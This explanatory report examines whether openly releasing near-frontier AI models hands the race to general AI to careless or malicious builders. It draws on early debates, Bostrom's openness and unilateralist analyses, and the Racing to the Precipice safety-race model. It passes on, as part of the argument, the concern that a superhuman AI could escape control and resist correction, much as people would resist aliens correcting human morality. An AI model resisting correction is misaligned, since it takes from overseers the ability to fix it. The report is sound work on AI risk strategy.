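# Open release of near-frontier AI and the race to finish general AI

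## What does the argument say, and where did it come from?

Open release of artificial intelligence means publishing an AI system so that people outside the organisation that built it can run, study and change it. Many developers instead keep the system on their own servers and sell access to it. For more than fifteen years, people who work on AI safety have disagreed about what would happen if developers kept publishing until it took very little further work to build a machine that could match humans at most intellectual tasks. Opponents of release think that careful, careless and malicious groups would then all be about equally close to building such a machine, and that luck would largely decide which of them built it first. Supporters reply that publication exposes errors and stops a small elite from being the only people to possess a decisive technology.

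### Terms

A modern AI system works mostly because of its parameters, or weights. These are numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts until the system performs well. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained weights of an open-weight model, though its developer may keep the training code and data private. Open-source AI also includes the code and methods, and sometimes the data, that someone else could use to rebuild the system.

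This difference matters when reading the older texts, because the people who began this dispute, between 2008 and 2016, were nearly always thinking of open source. They pictured a stranger copying designs and program code from a public website and using them to start the machine. An open-weight release instead gives the stranger a finished model to run and alter, but possibly not the knowledge of how its makers produced it.

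The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems at a given date, and a near-frontier model is within about a year of it in measured capability. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary and writers in this dispute often use the term loosely. Superintelligence is a system far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual domain. Compute is the hardware and computing time needed to train or run a model.

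A malicious actor is a builder that intends harm, while a careless actor is one that wants a good outcome or a profit but will not delay to make its system safe.

### The argument in five premises

No single author states the argument in full. Assembled from its various tellings, it runs as follows.

1. Release equalises knowledge. Once a developer publishes its work, every group that reads it can start from the same place, whatever that group had managed on its own.
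2. Only a short final step remains. The work between the public material and a finished general AI is small beside the work already done.
3. Anyone can take that step. The skill, money and compute involved are within reach of many groups, including groups that nobody has vetted.
4. Safety work costs time. A group that tests its system before finishing it moves more slowly than a group that does not, so careless actors are not behind and may be ahead.
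5. The first group to finish has a lasting effect on everyone, either because its system can forestall all later ones or because nobody can repair the damage if it fails.

It follows that a careful developer who publishes near the end of the race gives away its lead, the time it could have used to stop and test before the next developer caught up.

The argument has two possible conclusions, depending on how long safety work takes, and people confuse them. If it took no time, the groups would be level and luck would decide the winner. If it takes a good deal of time, careless groups win more often than they would by chance. Most of the early texts defend the second conclusion. Both conclusions depend on all of the premises. Someone who thinks the remaining work on general AI will take ten years, or will need a data centre that only three companies can afford, can accept every other premise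 and still see no great danger in release.

### The early case for open AGI

The first papers on the subject came from people who wanted openness. In *Open Source AI*, a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence in 2008, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison warned that AI might let a small group of people rule the rest, a threat he thought deserved attention alongside the more familiar one of machines against humanity. He reasoned from the way societies deal with experts. Whoever designs and funds superhuman AI acts on behalf of all humanity, willingly or not, much as an official acts for voters or a director for shareholders. With so much at stake, these agents face an intense temptation to serve themselves. Transparency is the usual protection against corrupt agents, and he argued that for AI it includes an open design.

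Hibbard also had a more technical reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, hoped for a design that could be mathematically proven to stay friendly to humans, however far the system developed. Hibbard doubted that such a proof was possible, because keeping an intention means acting on it in the physical world, and nobody can prove enough about that world. Without a guarantee, he thought, the next best thing was for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws. If someone did find a proof, open publication would be the best way to find mistakes in it.

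Hibbard acknowledged that open source "may enable malicious and incompetent people to build harmful AIs". He answered that benign and competent people should out-compete them, and that their AIs should then restrain the harmful ones. He relied on forecasts to argue that the benign would be faster. He thought AI would probably appear first in a liberal democracy, and that progress up to human level would be gradual, so the public would get used to talking computers and household robots and begin to argue about what was coming. Even after human-level AI, he thought years or decades might pass before any explosive growth in intelligence, because a mind has to spend time learning from the world. He argued that democratic governments, which have more technological resources than any other institution, would have enough warning to win a race that started from an open design.

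Hibbard accepted that there would be a race and that everyone would start from the same point, but he rejected the claim that the final step would be short enough for anyone to take. He was guessing about the future, without measurements. His evidence that open projects bring out the best in people came from his own visualisation software, and he called it anecdotal. His reply also depends on governments having time to use their advantage, so most of it would fail if the final step took weeks rather than years.

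Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, were more tentative. They were building OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, and preferred the open approach, but they called this preference intuitive and acknowledged real arguments against it. They distrusted self-appointed elites, even saintly ones, and expected a public codebase to attract better criticism than a private one. They also doubted that secrecy would keep malevolent people out, since outsiders can seize a closed group by force, its leaders can turn malevolent, and a member can defect for money or power. But they also saw a risk that terrorists would copy an open project and build something terrible from it. They thought that comparing the two approaches involved too many assumptions for anyone to do it rigorously, and that neither was a panacea.

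One of Goertzel and Pitt's nine recommendations was to develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later. They warned that if the world waits, technical infrastructure will build up until groups with little interest in ethics can rush ahead by brute force. The argument against them also rests on fear of a hasty builder, but Goertzel and Pitt thought that abundant hardware, more than open code, would give such a builder the chance.

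### "The hastiest party"

Between those two papers, in December 2010, a commenter made the contrary argument in a few sentences on LessWrong, a discussion forum whose members write a good deal about AI risk. The thread was *Best career models for doing research?*. The commenter argued that source code lets people launch a system as well as inspect it. If the code of a nearly finished AGI is published, many parties, instead of one, decide separately whether the safety measures are good enough, perhaps after rewriting the system's goals to suit themselves, "and the hastiest party's AGI wins". The commenter would have preferred to let trustworthy people study the code in a controlled place from which they could not remove it, but thought even that was risky, because a group known to have an AGI becomes a target for spies and attackers.

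This is already most of the argument, and the point that the number of deciders matters by itself is sharper here than in many later versions. The outcome depends on the least patient group, even if the average group is quite responsible. Suppose each of twenty groups has a 90 per cent chance of waiting until its system is safe. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty wait is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12 per cent.

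Another participant answered that sharing code keeps any one party from getting far ahead, and that there would be a race whether people shared or not. The first commenter replied that openness would give this protection only if four conditions all held, and estimated the probability of each: that AI never reaches a point of sudden runaway self-improvement (0.4); that everybody really shares, so that no bad organisation adds private refinements to the public code (0.2); that competing AIs stay in a stable balance of power throughout (0.05); and that a builder cannot gain capability by sacrificing the stability of the system's goals (0.5). Multiplying these as if they were independent gives 0.002, or one in five hundred. The product deserves little weight, and the list of conditions is more useful than the numbers, because the probabilities are one person's hunches and their independence is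 doubtful.

The condition about sharing immediately weakened the argument, because the defender of openness said that some organisations would of course keep their code secret. A secretive group can take everything the open group publishes, add its own improvements, and return nothing. Release could therefore leave the open developer behind instead of making the developers more equal.

### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

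The argument reached a wide audience in December 2015, when a group of Silicon Valley investors and researchers announced a new laboratory, OpenAI. Sam Altman, one of its two chairs, told the journalist Steven Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, and that people who repurposed it would not have to share the result. Levy asked whether this would empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman and his co-chair, Elon Musk, said they had debated the question, and Altman answered that many AIs would hold the occasional bad actor in check. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, responded within days with *Should AI Be Open?*. The essay opens with a parable about home-made atomic bombs, and Alexander revisited its argument in 2026.

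Alexander thought Levy had asked about the wrong villain. Anyone who worries that Dr. Evil will use a superintelligence is assuming that people can control one. Alexander wrote that he would count it as a victory if the first superintelligence did what any human at all wanted. He instead described a race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good is anyone who understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, and who will keep testing until they are confident it is safe. Dr. Amoral is anyone who does not worry about this and wants to finish first.

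In a fair contest Dr. Amoral wins, because building an AI is quicker than building one and then spending years checking how it behaves. The hope was that the best researchers would understand the stakes and join Dr. Good, putting that team so far ahead that it had time for the checks. Publishing the research removes that lead. Dr. Good's team works out the principles of AI and wisely holds back from switching anything on, but it puts its results on the internet. Dr. Amoral downloads them and runs the AI on a supercomputer. Alexander describes the risk of open source as "letting the most careless person in the world determine the speed of AI research".

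Alexander said explicitly that this depends on two assumptions. One is a hard takeoff, an abrupt jump in what AI can do. For example, a program about as clever as a cow on January 1 might, by February 1, have solved a famous mathematics problem and begun engineering on the scale of the solar system. If capability climbs slowly instead, many groups will have AIs of roughly equal strength and time to correct them, and he granted that OpenAI's plan makes the most sense in that case. If capability jumps, giving everyone an AI achieves little, because hardly any time passes between the first useful system and the point at which nobody controls any of them.

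He based his expectation of a jump on analogies. Evolution took some twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, then a few tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. Perhaps, then, the difficult engineering lies far below human level, and after that a designer need only make the artificial brain bigger. This is suggestive at best. Much of the progress from spears to nuclear weapons came from culture that people accumulated with much the same brains, so the comparison is weaker evidence about raw intelligence than it appears. Hibbard, facing the same uncertainty, had predicted a gradual climb.

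The other assumption is that control is hard. Computers do what their programmers wrote, which is often different from what the programmers meant. Alexander's example was Google Maps, which still occasionally sent a driver towards a cliff, even though it was a simple product that able engineers had refined for years and tens of millions of people had used. Google can patch its maps, but a system more capable than its makers might resist being patched, for the same reason that people would resist aliens who came to correct an error in human morality. The danger is greater if both assumptions hold. If AI goes quickly from cow-level to superhuman intelligence, it can only be tested at the cow level, and good behaviour there is weak evidence about a system with many more ways to cause trouble. Testing therefore has to be long and patient, and open release removes the time for it.

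Alexander also considered a sudden takeoff with AIs that stay obedient. He said Dr. Evil would then be a real worry after all, and that one should not hand him the research. A sudden takeoff therefore counts against release whether or not control is hard. In the essay, he says little about the remaining case, in which progress is slow and control is poor. Careless builders could do harm in that case, but others would have time to notice and respond. The case against release would then be much weaker than the one he made, because it would depend on how much harm came before the response.

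Alexander also had to show that concentrated power was the smaller danger, so he answered the fears about it one at a time. He argued that Microsoft once looked like a permanent monopolist, but rivals overtook it. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so the poor would not go without it, and governments break up companies that grow too strong. Even a corporation that ruled the world with an obedient superintelligence, in his view, would be a lesser evil than extinction. Hibbard would have rejected all of this. He considered rule by a small group one of the two great dangers and thought the temptation to it was nearly irresistible. Much of their disagreement comes from how they rank these catastrophes, which better forecasts of takeoff speed would not settle.

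Near the end, Alexander suggested a kinder reading of OpenAI. In this reading, several teams of the Dr. Amoral type were already moving faster than anyone had expected. Perhaps a careful group was publishing its work to get help from academics and open-source programmers because it had concluded that it could not keep up without them.

### Sutskever's email and the debate of 2016

OpenAI's leaders took the argument seriously in private. In a 2016 email, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who directed the laboratory's research, set out the same two conditions. He wrote that if capability jumps suddenly, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then a laboratory that publishes all its work makes it easier for someone unscrupulous with enormous computing power to build unsafe AI. He concluded that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. The "Open" in the name, he wrote, meant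 that everyone should share in the benefits of AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, because it helped recruitment.

That last remark partly supports Alexander's guess about why a careful group might publish. The rest of the email improves the argument in two ways. First, it makes the danger of publishing depend on timing. While general AI is far away, published work still leaves everyone with a lot to do, so a careful developer loses little by sharing. The danger comes from publishing the last pieces. Second, it suggests that the final step takes a lot of hardware, since the person Sutskever feared has an overwhelming amount of it. Alexander's Dr. Amoral also has a supercomputer. So neither Sutskever nor Alexander quite believed that *anyone* could finish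 the job, and neither addressed the empirical question of how many groups could.

The public debate resumed in March 2016, when Hibbard, Ben Goertzel and several colleagues launched a petition for transparency in AI. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, replied on the petition's mailing list, in Hibbard's thread *Getting the word out about the petition* (2016). She favoured transparency about what AI is for and how it works, but thought that open-sourcing advanced AI would be dangerous, especially if buggy code reached laypeople. She feared incompetence, which, like carelessness, can cause harm that nobody intended.

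A day later, Hibbard (2016) responded to Alexander's essay in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He fairly restated the objection as one about people of "bad or careless intention", then discussed takeoff speed and how much computing power the first human-level AI would need. He wrote that he wanted public opinion to be overwhelmingly in favour of transparency and against secret, large-scale AI projects.

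Goertzel's reply, in *Transparent AGI* (2016), contains the most useful concession from the side of openness. He argued that the case for secrecy depends on what general AI turns out to be like. If it has a fairly small and simple design that gives whoever knows it a dramatic advantage, there is a reasonable case for keeping the design secret, provided one trusts the people who hold it. If the first powerful AGI is instead a large assembly of different components that took years to improve, secrecy is less useful. The design would leak anyway, because big companies lose staff and are bad at keeping secrets for long, and a large and varied community is good at building such a system. Goertzel expected the second kind of system, but the condition under which he accepted secrecy is very close to the opposing argument's premise that the final step to general AI is short.

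He also argued that openness doesn't put careful developers at a disadvantage, because an altruistic elite can always copy a public codebase and perfect its own version. But everyone else can do the same. The 2010 commenters had already pointed out that a private copy saves its owner from having to use bad software, but does much less to protect the owner from what other people run.

By August the discussion had moved on to what a developer might release. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, rejected both complete secrecy and complete openness. She thought strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and the membership of ethics boards, was safe to share. Here she followed the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that openness about technical matters does good in the short term but can intensify a race in the long term. Among technical materials, she considered papers and data less dangerous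 than code, because it is hard to reconstruct a working system from a description. Publishing all the code needed to run an AGI would be "extremely unsafe", since anyone with enough computing power could start it and it might be impossible to stop. She suggested that a developer publish the code that defines the system's goals and withhold the code that makes it good at achieving them.

Krakovna's categories weaken the premise that release equalises knowledge, because how far it closes the gap between groups depends on what the developer releases. She lists papers, data and source code, but not trained parameters, which became the subject of most of the later dispute. Open weights are hard to place in her categories because they can be released without the data and training code, yet they are a working system that spares recipients the difficult work of reconstruction.

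### Careless builders and malicious ones

Most of these writers sometimes discussed people who mean harm and sometimes people who are merely in a hurry. Hibbard mentioned the malicious and the incompetent together and gave the same answer to both. Sutskever's "unscrupulous" builder could be either. Alexander distinguished the two, and his argument is only about the careless builder.

This affects which replies to the argument work. Goertzel and Pitt observed that much dangerous knowledge is already public and that terrorist groups rarely use it. They thought this was because the people who join such groups can seldom turn published science into working machinery. The point has some force for malicious actors, although they admitted that they could not estimate how far it extends. It offers no reassurance about Dr. Amoral, who is a capable engineer with funding and a supercomputer, and who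 may run a respected company. Threats of punishment will not slow him much either, since he does not expect anything to go wrong. The hope that a well-meaning majority will restrain a few wrongdoers is also hard to apply to him, because he belongs to that majority.

The worry about careless actors depends much more on AI being hard to control than the worry about malicious ones does. If it turns out to be fairly easy to make an AI do what its owner asks, Dr. Amoral's haste would do little harm, and his AI would work on the product he was selling. A malicious actor would become more dangerous, because his AI would obey him too. Evidence that control is easier than Alexander feared would therefore weaken his argument and strengthen the older worry about malicious actors, which he had set aside.

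Secrecy also doesn't prevent carelessness. Goertzel asked readers to compare the chances of disaster from three groups: a nasty one, a well-intentioned one, and one with narrow commercial or military aims. He conceded that openness probably raises the first risk, but he suspected that closed development raises the other two, especially the third, because commercial goals lead people to overlook risks. The third group is like Dr. Amoral, except that it works from its own plans in a closed laboratory. Alexander believed that several such teams were already at work. If so, withholding Dr. Good's research would only deprive them of its contribution, and the harm from releasing it would depend on how far behind they would have been without it.

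## If everyone starts from the same work, is finishing first a matter of chance?

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Krakovna followed on the long-term risks of openness, examined how openness would affect a careful developer's lead. He mostly used "openness" to mean publishing all code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as possible. He reasoned that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. He therefore expected more groups to have systems close to the state of the art, and the last stage of the race to be tighter.

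### From several missing ideas to one

Bostrom also considered how a group's size affects its chance of winning. Under perfectly closed development, every group has to make all the discoveries itself. He thought the odds of winning would then rise faster than in proportion to size, unless the successful design is extremely simple. Under open development, the winner may only have to add one final insight to work that everyone shares, and the odds would rise roughly in proportion to size.

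He explains why in a footnote, warning that the model is too simple to be realistic. Suppose that building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and that each researcher has the same small chance per year of finding any particular one. Within the time available, a lone researcher finds each idea with probability *p*, and all of them with probability *p*ᵏ. A larger group finds each idea with a higher probability, *q*, and all of them with probability *q*ᵏ. The group is therefore (*q*/*p*)ᵏ times as likely to find them all, and this advantage grows with every extra idea required. Publishing everything except the last idea reduces *k* to one, and the advantage to *q*/*p*.

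Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers is competing with a hundred groups of ten, and ideas are so rare that even the company will probably miss any given one. If general AI needs three ideas and nobody shares, the company is about a million times as likely to succeed as any one small group, and ten thousand times as likely as all hundred together. If everyone already has two of the ideas, the company is still about a hundred times as likely to succeed as any one small group, but no more likely than the hundred together, so one of the small groups would finish first about half the time.

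According to Bostrom, openness helps small groups in this way only if the world already has enough hardware and is missing only an algorithm. If hardware is the bottleneck, open code favours whoever already has the money and the computers.

### Odds in proportion to effort

The case of one missing insight can be turned into a model of who finishes first. Give each group *i* a rate rᵢ, which is its chance per month of taking the final step, and let this rate stay constant for as long as the group keeps trying. The probability that group *i* finishes before all the others is then

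rᵢ / (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ).

Even if luck decides which group finishes first, the groups do not have equal odds. Each group's chance of winning is proportional to its share of the total effective effort. A group that works twice as effectively as another has twice its chance, and a group that contributes a hundredth of the effort has a 1% chance. If careful groups did nearly all the work, a careful group would almost certainly win.

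Suppose, using invented rates, that the careful groups together finish at a rate of 0.95 a month and the careless ones at 0.05. A careless group then finishes first 5 per cent of the time. Publication alone does not make that figure alarming, and someone who trusted most developers might accept it.

A careless group is more likely to win if safety work takes time. Bostrom's example was a team that needs six months to design, install and test a way of controlling its AI after the rest of the system works. He was particularly concerned about control methods that depend on the details of the finished system, because nobody can prepare those in advance. To win, a careful group must first get its system working before any careless group does, which has a probability of 0.95. No careless group may then finish during the next six months, which has a probability of *e* to the power −0.05 × 6, or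 about 0.74. The product is 0.70, so a careless group wins about 30 per cent of the time.

If the careful groups also start on the final step six months before anyone else, the lead and the delay cancel, and the careless groups' chance falls back to 5 per cent. Publishing the work gives up the lead and returns the figure to 30 per cent. What matters is the time for safety work minus the lead:

| Safety work minus lead | Chance that a careless group wins |
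|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 3 months | 18% |
| 6 months | 30% |
| 12 months | 48% |
| 24 months | 71% |

Bostrom had this effect in mind when he argued that openness removes the option of pausing. In the model, a careful group can still pause, but it then risks a careless group finishing first, and how large that risk is depends on how quickly the careless groups are working.

By the same arithmetic, being better at research barely helps a careful group that has no lead. If the careful groups worked twice as fast, the careless groups' chance after a six-month delay would fall only from 30 to 28 per cent. Even if the careful groups finished instantly once the delay ended, it would still be 26 per cent, because the careless ones would have had six months to themselves. The delay matters much less if the remaining work takes years rather than weeks. If every group worked at a tenth of the assumed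 rate, the same delay would raise the careless groups' chance only from 5 to about 8 per cent.

Bostrom described a second use for a lead, which the model leaves out. A safe AI may be less effective than an unsafe one, since it might run a hundred times slower, for instance, or its developer might have to restrict what it can do. A developer that is well ahead can accept this for a while and use the time to find a better method of control or to get others to agree not to launch dangerous systems. In a close race, a rival with a faster system can overtake the safer developer. Finishing first would then not be enough, and the 5 per cent figure would be too optimistic.

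In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) examined how long a pause is worth having from the point of view of people alive today, who go on dying of other causes while they wait. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan was to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warned that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good. The best delay was short both when safety work progressed very quickly, because little waiting was needed, and when it progressed very slowly, because waiting achieved little. At rates in between, it could last several years. When its system is nearly finished, a careful developer might therefore need a lead of anything from a couple of months to longer than any company has had reason to expect.

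### A careless winner, or one careless group somewhere

Bostrom also argued that a large enough pool of competitors would probably contain at least one team willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. That does not mean such a team would win. Suppose each group independently has a 1 per cent chance of being careless. The chance that at least one is careless is about 10 per cent with 10 groups and about 99 per cent with 500. But if all the groups work at the same speed and nobody pauses, the chance that the *winner* is careless is 1 per cent in both cases, because adding groups adds careful ones as well.

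Pausing brings the two claims closer together. The number of groups matters mainly because careful groups want to wait. If each group has about a 1 per cent chance of finishing each month, and the careful ones spend six months on safety, the chance of a careless winner is about 1.5 per cent with 10 groups and 26 per cent with 500. With more groups, more are careless, and the first careless group finishes sooner.

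Which probability matters depends on whether the first AGI can prevent or contain later ones. If it can, who finishes first matters most, but otherwise a single careless group may be dangerous even if it finishes tenth. Asya Bergal, writing for the research project AI Impacts, described a scenario in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one. In a related case, the safe system comes first but cannot protect people from the unsafe ones that soon follow. She expected the danger to be greatest if individuals gain access to much more computing power and unsafe AGI is much easier to build. In her second case, the relevant probability is closer to 99 per cent than to 1 per cent.

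The 99 per cent figure holds only if the groups are independent. They would not be entirely independent, because they would read the same safety research, hire from the same universities and often work under the same laws. If these shared influences make most groups careful, the chance that at least one is careless falls well below 99 per cent. The danger is that they could instead make many groups careless at once.

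### When every group means well

The discussion so far has treated carelessness as a fixed trait of some groups. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that honest mistakes can have much the same effect. In their model, several people can each take some action alone, and all of them want what is best for everyone. Each estimates the action's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful and each person has a probability *p* of misjudging it, the probability that at least one of *N* people acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

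The average estimate in such a group can be quite accurate, but the most optimistic person determines whether anyone acts. Suppose the true value of the action is below zero by one standard deviation of the estimators' error. Each person then has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. With four people, the chance that someone acts is about 50 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a few rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many others could have done so earlier but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

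Open release involves two decisions of this kind. Any developer with a near-frontier system can publish it, whatever the others think, and nobody can recall the copies. Then anyone who can finish the work has to decide whether the result is safe to switch on. A group could get this second decision wrong even after months of honest testing. The 1 per cent in the earlier example counted only careless groups, so it may be too low.

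As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They can pool their information, or defer to a vote or an existing institution. They can also correct for the curse privately, by estimating the action's value on the assumption that everyone else has decided against it. In one version of the model, each of four people should act only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. For the harmful action just described, this rule lowers the chance that someone acts from about 50 to about 9 per cent.

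*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* fairly concludes that the unilateralist's curse doesn't affect all independent action, since people who know they are fallible will act more cautiously. But open release makes that correction harder. A group usually needs some idea of how many others face the same decision to choose the right threshold for acting, and nobody knows how many people who downloaded a model could finish the work. Voting is even harder, because the voters would have to find one another.

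*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes a broader objection, which builds on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues. They accept that many advances people now value began with individuals who ignored the majority, and that it is not clear history would have gone better if those individuals had conformed. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with the same access presumably thought it wrong to do so. But they add that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that people in the past were often too deferential, so a bias towards independent action may have done some good. The historical record is also weak evidence here because it consists of mistakes that people survived, while the argument against release concerns one they might not survive.

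The curse can also stop people from doing something good. If an action requires everyone's cooperation, the most pessimistic member can prevent it, and Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse. If a pause only works when every group joins, one well-meaning group that thinks the pause is a mistake can end it.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The lottery model depends on only one step being left. With more steps, luck matters less, because good luck on one step and bad luck on another tend to cancel out. Suppose one group works at half the speed of another. With one step left, the slower group wins a third of the time. With three steps of the same kind, it wins 21 per cent of the time, and with ten, 6.5 per cent. If Goertzel was right that AGI will be a large assembly of components, the race after a release would be more like the ten-step case, provided the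 groups kept their later work to themselves.

Because the model's success rate is constant, a group that has failed for five years is no more likely to succeed next month than one that downloaded the same material this morning. Economists assumed a constant rate in many early studies of patent races, but Doraszelski (2003) dropped the assumption in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*. In his model, a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment depends partly on its current effort and partly on the knowledge it has built up. Past work therefore improves a firm's chances, unless the knowledge part is set to zero, which gives the earlier model. Knowledge can also fade, for instance when experienced staff leave.

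A developer can publish its code and papers, but its staff still remember which experiments failed and why, so a release probably wouldn't remove all of the original team's advantage. In the earlier example, even doubling the careful groups' speed did little to offset a six-month delay. Experience therefore protects a careful group much better if it gives the group a head start than if it only speeds up the group's work.

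The effect of learning from failure also depends on who learns. If groups publish their failed attempts and all of them speed up equally, each group's odds of finishing first stay the same when nobody pauses, but pausing becomes more dangerous. Doubling everyone's rate raises the careless groups' chance of finishing first after a six-month pause from 30 to 48 per cent.

Assuming fixed rates also leaves out how groups respond to being behind. In many older models with several stages, a follower reduces its effort and falls further back. Doraszelski found conditions in which the follower eventually works harder than the leader. He gives the example of Celera Genomics, which entered the race to sequence the human genome as the underdog in 1998 and, by his account, completed a draft before the public project did. So a careful developer's lead might shrink without any release, and a release should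 be blamed only for the loss of the part that would otherwise have lasted. But *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* finds that a follower will not compete unless it has some hope of jumping ahead. A release could give that hope to groups that would otherwise have stayed out. If such newcomers doubled the careless groups' combined rate, the chance of a careless winner after a six-month delay would rise from 30 to about 50 per cent.

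*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers have proprietary techniques that make a measurable difference, but that these matter less for pushing the frontier than for building smaller models that perform well with little computing power. Publishing those techniques might therefore help groups with modest hardware a good deal but do little to change the order of the leading laboratories. The finding concerns language models that companies have already built, and any insight still missing for general AI could be of a different kind.

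The assumption of independent attempts may matter most. Groups that start from the same code may be waiting for the same thing, such as a cheaper chip or a published result with the missing idea. When it arrives, they could all finish within days of each other. If the careful groups then stop for six months, a careless group, if there is one, will almost certainly finish first. With 500 groups and a 1 per cent chance that each is careless, the chance of a careless winner would be about 99 per cent, compared with 26 per cent if finishing times were independent.

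Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a much more favourable conclusion about openness by letting the competitors choose their speed. In his model, laboratories gain commercially from arriving early, but a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all of them stood to gain. If every laboratory publishes its findings at once, none can get ahead, so none gains by hurrying. Each laboratory's research also advances all the others, so each bears the full risk that its own research adds. They therefore slow down to the pace that a common rule would set. In his main example, an illustrative scenario with three laboratories, this lengthens the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69.

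Gan and Bostrom differ over what happens to the last idea. In Gan's ideal case, whoever finds it publishes it at once, so nobody takes the final step alone. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late and that laboratories keep some research private. He also finds that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every laboratory. The 2010 objection about groups that take without sharing therefore still applies, and a careful laboratory cannot resolve it by being more open.

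## Does a closer race make the competitors less careful?

So far, this report has treated carelessness as either a fixed trait of some groups or an honest mistake, unaffected by what rivals do. But a developer that would spend six months on tests when it is two years ahead may spend only two weeks on them when it is a month ahead. If so, publishing a near-frontier system makes careful groups less careful, in addition to bringing careless newcomers into the race.

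*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a small mathematical model of this effect. Much of the later work on AI races builds on it.

### Choosing how safe to be

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions hold a team back, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

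A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the two teams. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more ability matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score, which can overturn any difference in ability when μ is 1 but rarely will when μ is 10.

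Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation, because organisations know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build. All the teams then face the same decision, so they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things change:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, rather than watching a rival win, is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ.
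- If it was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, a disaster is now more likely by ε. It therefore loses ε/*n*.

No team wants to change its choice when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if μ is at least *en*. The number of teams affects only the loss. A team suffers from its own recklessness only if it wins, and the more rivals it has, the less likely it is to win. With full enmity and μ = 4, two teams choose complete safety. Five teams choose 0.8, so one race in five ends in disaster.

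### Knowing who is ahead

If each team knows its own capability *x* but not the others', its best choice is *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again with a maximum of 1. Weak teams take more risks than strong ones, which expect to win even if they are careful.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the best team and the next one matters, and the leader chooses a precaution level of *s* = Δ/*e*. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is ahead by 0.3 sets its precautions at 0.3, because if it took any more, a rival that took none could overtake it. The leader then wins the race, but has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

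Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives these risks of disaster at full enmity:

| | Two teams, μ = 4 | Five teams, μ = 4 | Two teams, μ = 10 | Five teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know no capabilities | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Each team knows only its own | 8% | 33% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Every team knows them all | 23% | 45% | 10% | 22% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that knowledge made the race more dangerous. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low.

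Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but not when μ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak as well, which becomes less likely with each team that joins. At full enmity, going from two teams to five lowers the risk once μ is above about 7.3. This result would support open release only in a world with many teams whose abilities differ widely and stay secret, but publication makes their abilities more alike.

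### What a release would change

A release increases *n*, because it lets in groups that could not have competed before. It also reduces μ, because only differences in capability affect who wins, and a release gives most to the teams that had least. Teams also learn more about each other, because each now knows the minimum the others can do. They still cannot see what each group has added in private, so their knowledge falls between the private and public cases.

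Suppose two closed teams have full enmity, μ is 4, and each team knows only its own capability. The risk of disaster is then 8 per cent. If a release raises the number of teams to five, halves μ to 2 and makes every team's capability public, the risk rises to 67 per cent.

Openness may also reduce enmity. Losing matters less if the winner will publish its system or share its profits, and Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to make teams less hostile. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on their model to study a promise by developers to share very large profits. In the example above, halving enmity would bring the risk down from 67 to 45 per cent. Getting it back to 8 per cent would require enmity to fall from 1 to about 0.07, at which point the teams would hardly care who won. The inputs are invented, but the example shows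 that a modest increase in goodwill would not make up for a much closer race.

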